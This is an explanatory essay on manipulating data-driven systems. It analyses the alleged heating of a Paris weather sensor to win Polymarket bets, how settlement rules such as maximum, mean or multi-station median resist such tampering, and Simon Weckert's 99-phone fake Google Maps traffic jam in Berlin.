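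The betting records are weaker evidence, because with enough traders, someone will usually hold a long-shot bet that happens to win. Bubblemaps did find that the $119 bet was 20 times the trader's typical stake, and the trader later deleted the account. The heavy betting doesn't show that many people knew in advance, because a sudden jump in temperature would itself attract bets. Nothing published so far proves that any winning trader touched the sensor or knew someone who did.

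Members of a French weather forum speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hair dryer to heat the sensor, while other people online suggested a lighter. Euronews (2026) called the hair dryer story unverified. Hallali considers it plausible because a portable heat source near the sensor could raise the reading by several degrees within minutes, but he did not claim to know that anyone had used a hair dryer.

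The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the French police's cybercrime office, according to iGaming Capital's *France orders ISPs to block access to Polymarket*. Investigators do not seem to have announced an arrest or a cause. On 16 July, the president of ANJ, the French gambling regulator, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (ANJ, *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). ANJ gave several reasons, including that weather sensors "may have been hacked". Polymarket challenged the block in August, according to Dawson's *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator's blocking action* (2026). Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* found no indication that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings.

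### Why a daily maximum suits an attacker with heat

If the highest reading so far is M, and someone adds h degrees to a later reading x, the new maximum is

max(M, x + h)

When a bet settles on the maximum temperature a sensor records, an attacker who can only add heat can raise that maximum but never lower it. One short spike can make a bet on a higher temperature win, but the attacker cannot make a losing bet on a lower temperature win. The attacker needs access to only one sensor and needs to know only the public settlement rule.

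On 15 April, the reading jumped 5 degrees. The first 1.9 degrees only brought it back to the afternoon's high, so the day's maximum rose by 3.1 degrees. The same heat during the warmest part of the afternoon would have raised the maximum by the full 5 degrees. But a bettor who waits until evening gets much better odds, because by then most traders believe they know the result.

The kind of bet also determines how precise an attacker must be. An attacker who bets against 18 °C needs only a large enough rise, as in an untargeted attack. Betting on exactly 22 °C is like a targeted attack, because too much or too little heat loses the bet.

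### Maximum, mean, median and other stations

Suppose a station records seven temperatures in a day: 12, 14, 16, 18, 17, 15 and 13 °C. An attacker heats the sensor during the fifth reading, which rises from 17 to 22 °C. Two nearby stations record daily highs of 17 and 18 °C.

| How the bet is settled | Without the spike | With the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum at one station | 18 | 22 |
| Mean at one station | 15 | 15.7 |
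| Median at one station | 15 | 15 |
| Median of the three stations' maxima | 18 | 18 |

Added heat cannot lower any of these results, but it raises some far more than others. The mean rises by the total degrees added across all readings, divided by the number of readings. If a station averaged its temperature over a whole day, an extra 5 °C for 12 minutes would raise the mean by only about 0.04 °C.

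The median stays the same because the altered reading was already above it. Heating the sensor during the reading of 15 instead could raise the median only to 16, the next reading up, however hot the sensor became. Attackers would have to alter four of the seven readings to raise the median as high as they liked. A heater that ran all day would still raise the maximum, mean and median equally, so the mean and median protect only against attackers with limited time.

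People who bet on the weather or insure against it may care more about the hottest part of the day than about its median temperature. A compromise is to settle bets by the highest hourly average. On 15 April, 5 extra degrees for 12 minutes would have raised an hourly average of 16.9 °C to 17.9 °C. If the afternoon's 18.8 °C had lasted about an hour, that spike would not have changed the result. An attacker would have needed to keep up the heat for nearly 23 minutes to change it.

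Using the median of three stations forces an attacker to heat at least two of them, but the result then describes the wider area instead of one place. The market could instead cancel all bets when one station differs from the others by more than, say, 3 degrees. That rule would catch the spike in the example, but a trader who was about to lose could then heat a sensor to get the stake back.

Polymarket switched to a station at Paris–Le Bourget Airport on 19 April. This changed which station an attacker would need to target, but did not add a check against other stations. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi, a competitor, announced in August that it would use data from The Weather Company to verify some weather bets. A second data provider helps only if it uses other sensors or checks the readings for anomalies, because otherwise it would repeat the same station's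 false temperature.

### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert released a video in which a handcart full of smartphones moves through Berlin while Google Maps marks the streets red. *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the work's page on his website, with a text by Ahlert, describes 99 second-hand phones creating a "virtual traffic jam" that sends cars along other routes. It gives no figures for how many drivers changed course.

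Weckert described the preparations in an interview, Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). The idea came from a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam on a street full of people, with no cars nearby. He needed more than a year to gather enough phones for a single day. Buying them was too expensive, even second-hand, so he borrowed some from friends and rented the rest. Each had its own SIM card and Google account. According to the interview, others repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

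Google did not dispute the result. Its spokesperson said in 9to5Google's *Google Maps 'hack' uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* that the company liked to see creative uses of Google Maps, which help to improve it. The spokesperson added that Google could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, but "we haven't quite cracked traveling by wagon". Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that a Google Maps engineer wrote on Twitter that the stunt was possible. Google published no data from the streets, so the details of the trick come from Weckert.

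He said the jam appeared only while the cart was moving, and he often had to pull the cart up and down the same street. He also said the jam disappeared when a vehicle using Google Maps drove past at normal speed.

That last detail suggests that Google Maps did not simply average the phones' speeds. If 99 phones move at 5 km/h and one car passes at 50 km/h, the average is only about 5.5 km/h, which would look like a severe jam. A rule that gave most weight to the fastest vehicle would fit Weckert's observation better. Such a rule would also be sensible, because a car can hardly drive at normal speed through a real jam, while slow phones may belong to pedestrians.

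A rule that uses the highest speed would protect a street from a false traffic jam, because adding slow phones cannot lower the maximum, just as adding heat cannot lower the highest temperature. The Berlin attacker wanted to lower the result and the presumed Paris attacker wanted to raise it, so using the maximum would help defend against the first and expose the system to the second. A motorcycle weaving through stationary traffic could also make a real jam disappear from the map, though distinguishing motorcycles from cars would help with that.

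Weckert used 99 phones, far fewer than the thousands of devices in the simulated attacks on crowd forecasts, but his goal was also much smaller. He changed the map for one quiet street at a time, and only while no data from real drivers contradicted the data from his phones.

### Motive, cost and the cases nobody notices

Whatever caused the jumps in Paris, the payouts could give someone a motive to heat a thermometer. ANJ warns in *Prediction market platforms* that people who can influence an event they have bet on have a financial incentive to do so. The sums are growing, and Gil reports that trading on Kalshi's climate and weather markets is on pace to reach $1.1 billion a year. Some insurance policies create a similar incentive, because they pay out when a reading meets a set condition, without proof of any loss. Weckert's motive was artistic, so his action is weak evidence of how often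 someone would fake a traffic jam for profit.

Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the airport's weather readings for take-offs and landings, and Hallali warned that errors in them can be dangerous. Someone who tampered with the readings only to win a bet could unintentionally cause that danger.

More is known about what the attack required in Berlin than in Paris. Weckert needed dozens of helpers' phones and a day of walking, but no special equipment. In Paris, only the traders' stakes are known. If someone did heat the sensor, the equipment was probably cheap, but reaching the sensor may have been difficult. Claims that the station was practically unguarded come from the same kind of online discussion as the hair dryer story.

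Both incidents show that a simple change can be enough to distort the output of a system that relies on one sensor or accepts phone data without checking it. Weckert did not calculate a perturbation, and nothing published suggests that anyone did so in Paris, so neither incident shows whether optimised attacks that use gradients, surrogate models or carefully designed patterns of light would work outside the laboratory.

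These incidents also do not show how common such attacks are, because public reports tend to miss the subtle ones. Weckert publicised his own attack. In Paris, weather enthusiasts, traders and a meteorologist with clients at the airport noticed jumps of 4 and 5 degrees on cool evenings. A much smaller change could have been enough to win a bet. If a market rounds to the nearest degree, raising an afternoon high from 18.4 to 18.6 °C changes the result from 18 to 19, and probably nobody would question a difference of 0.2 degrees.
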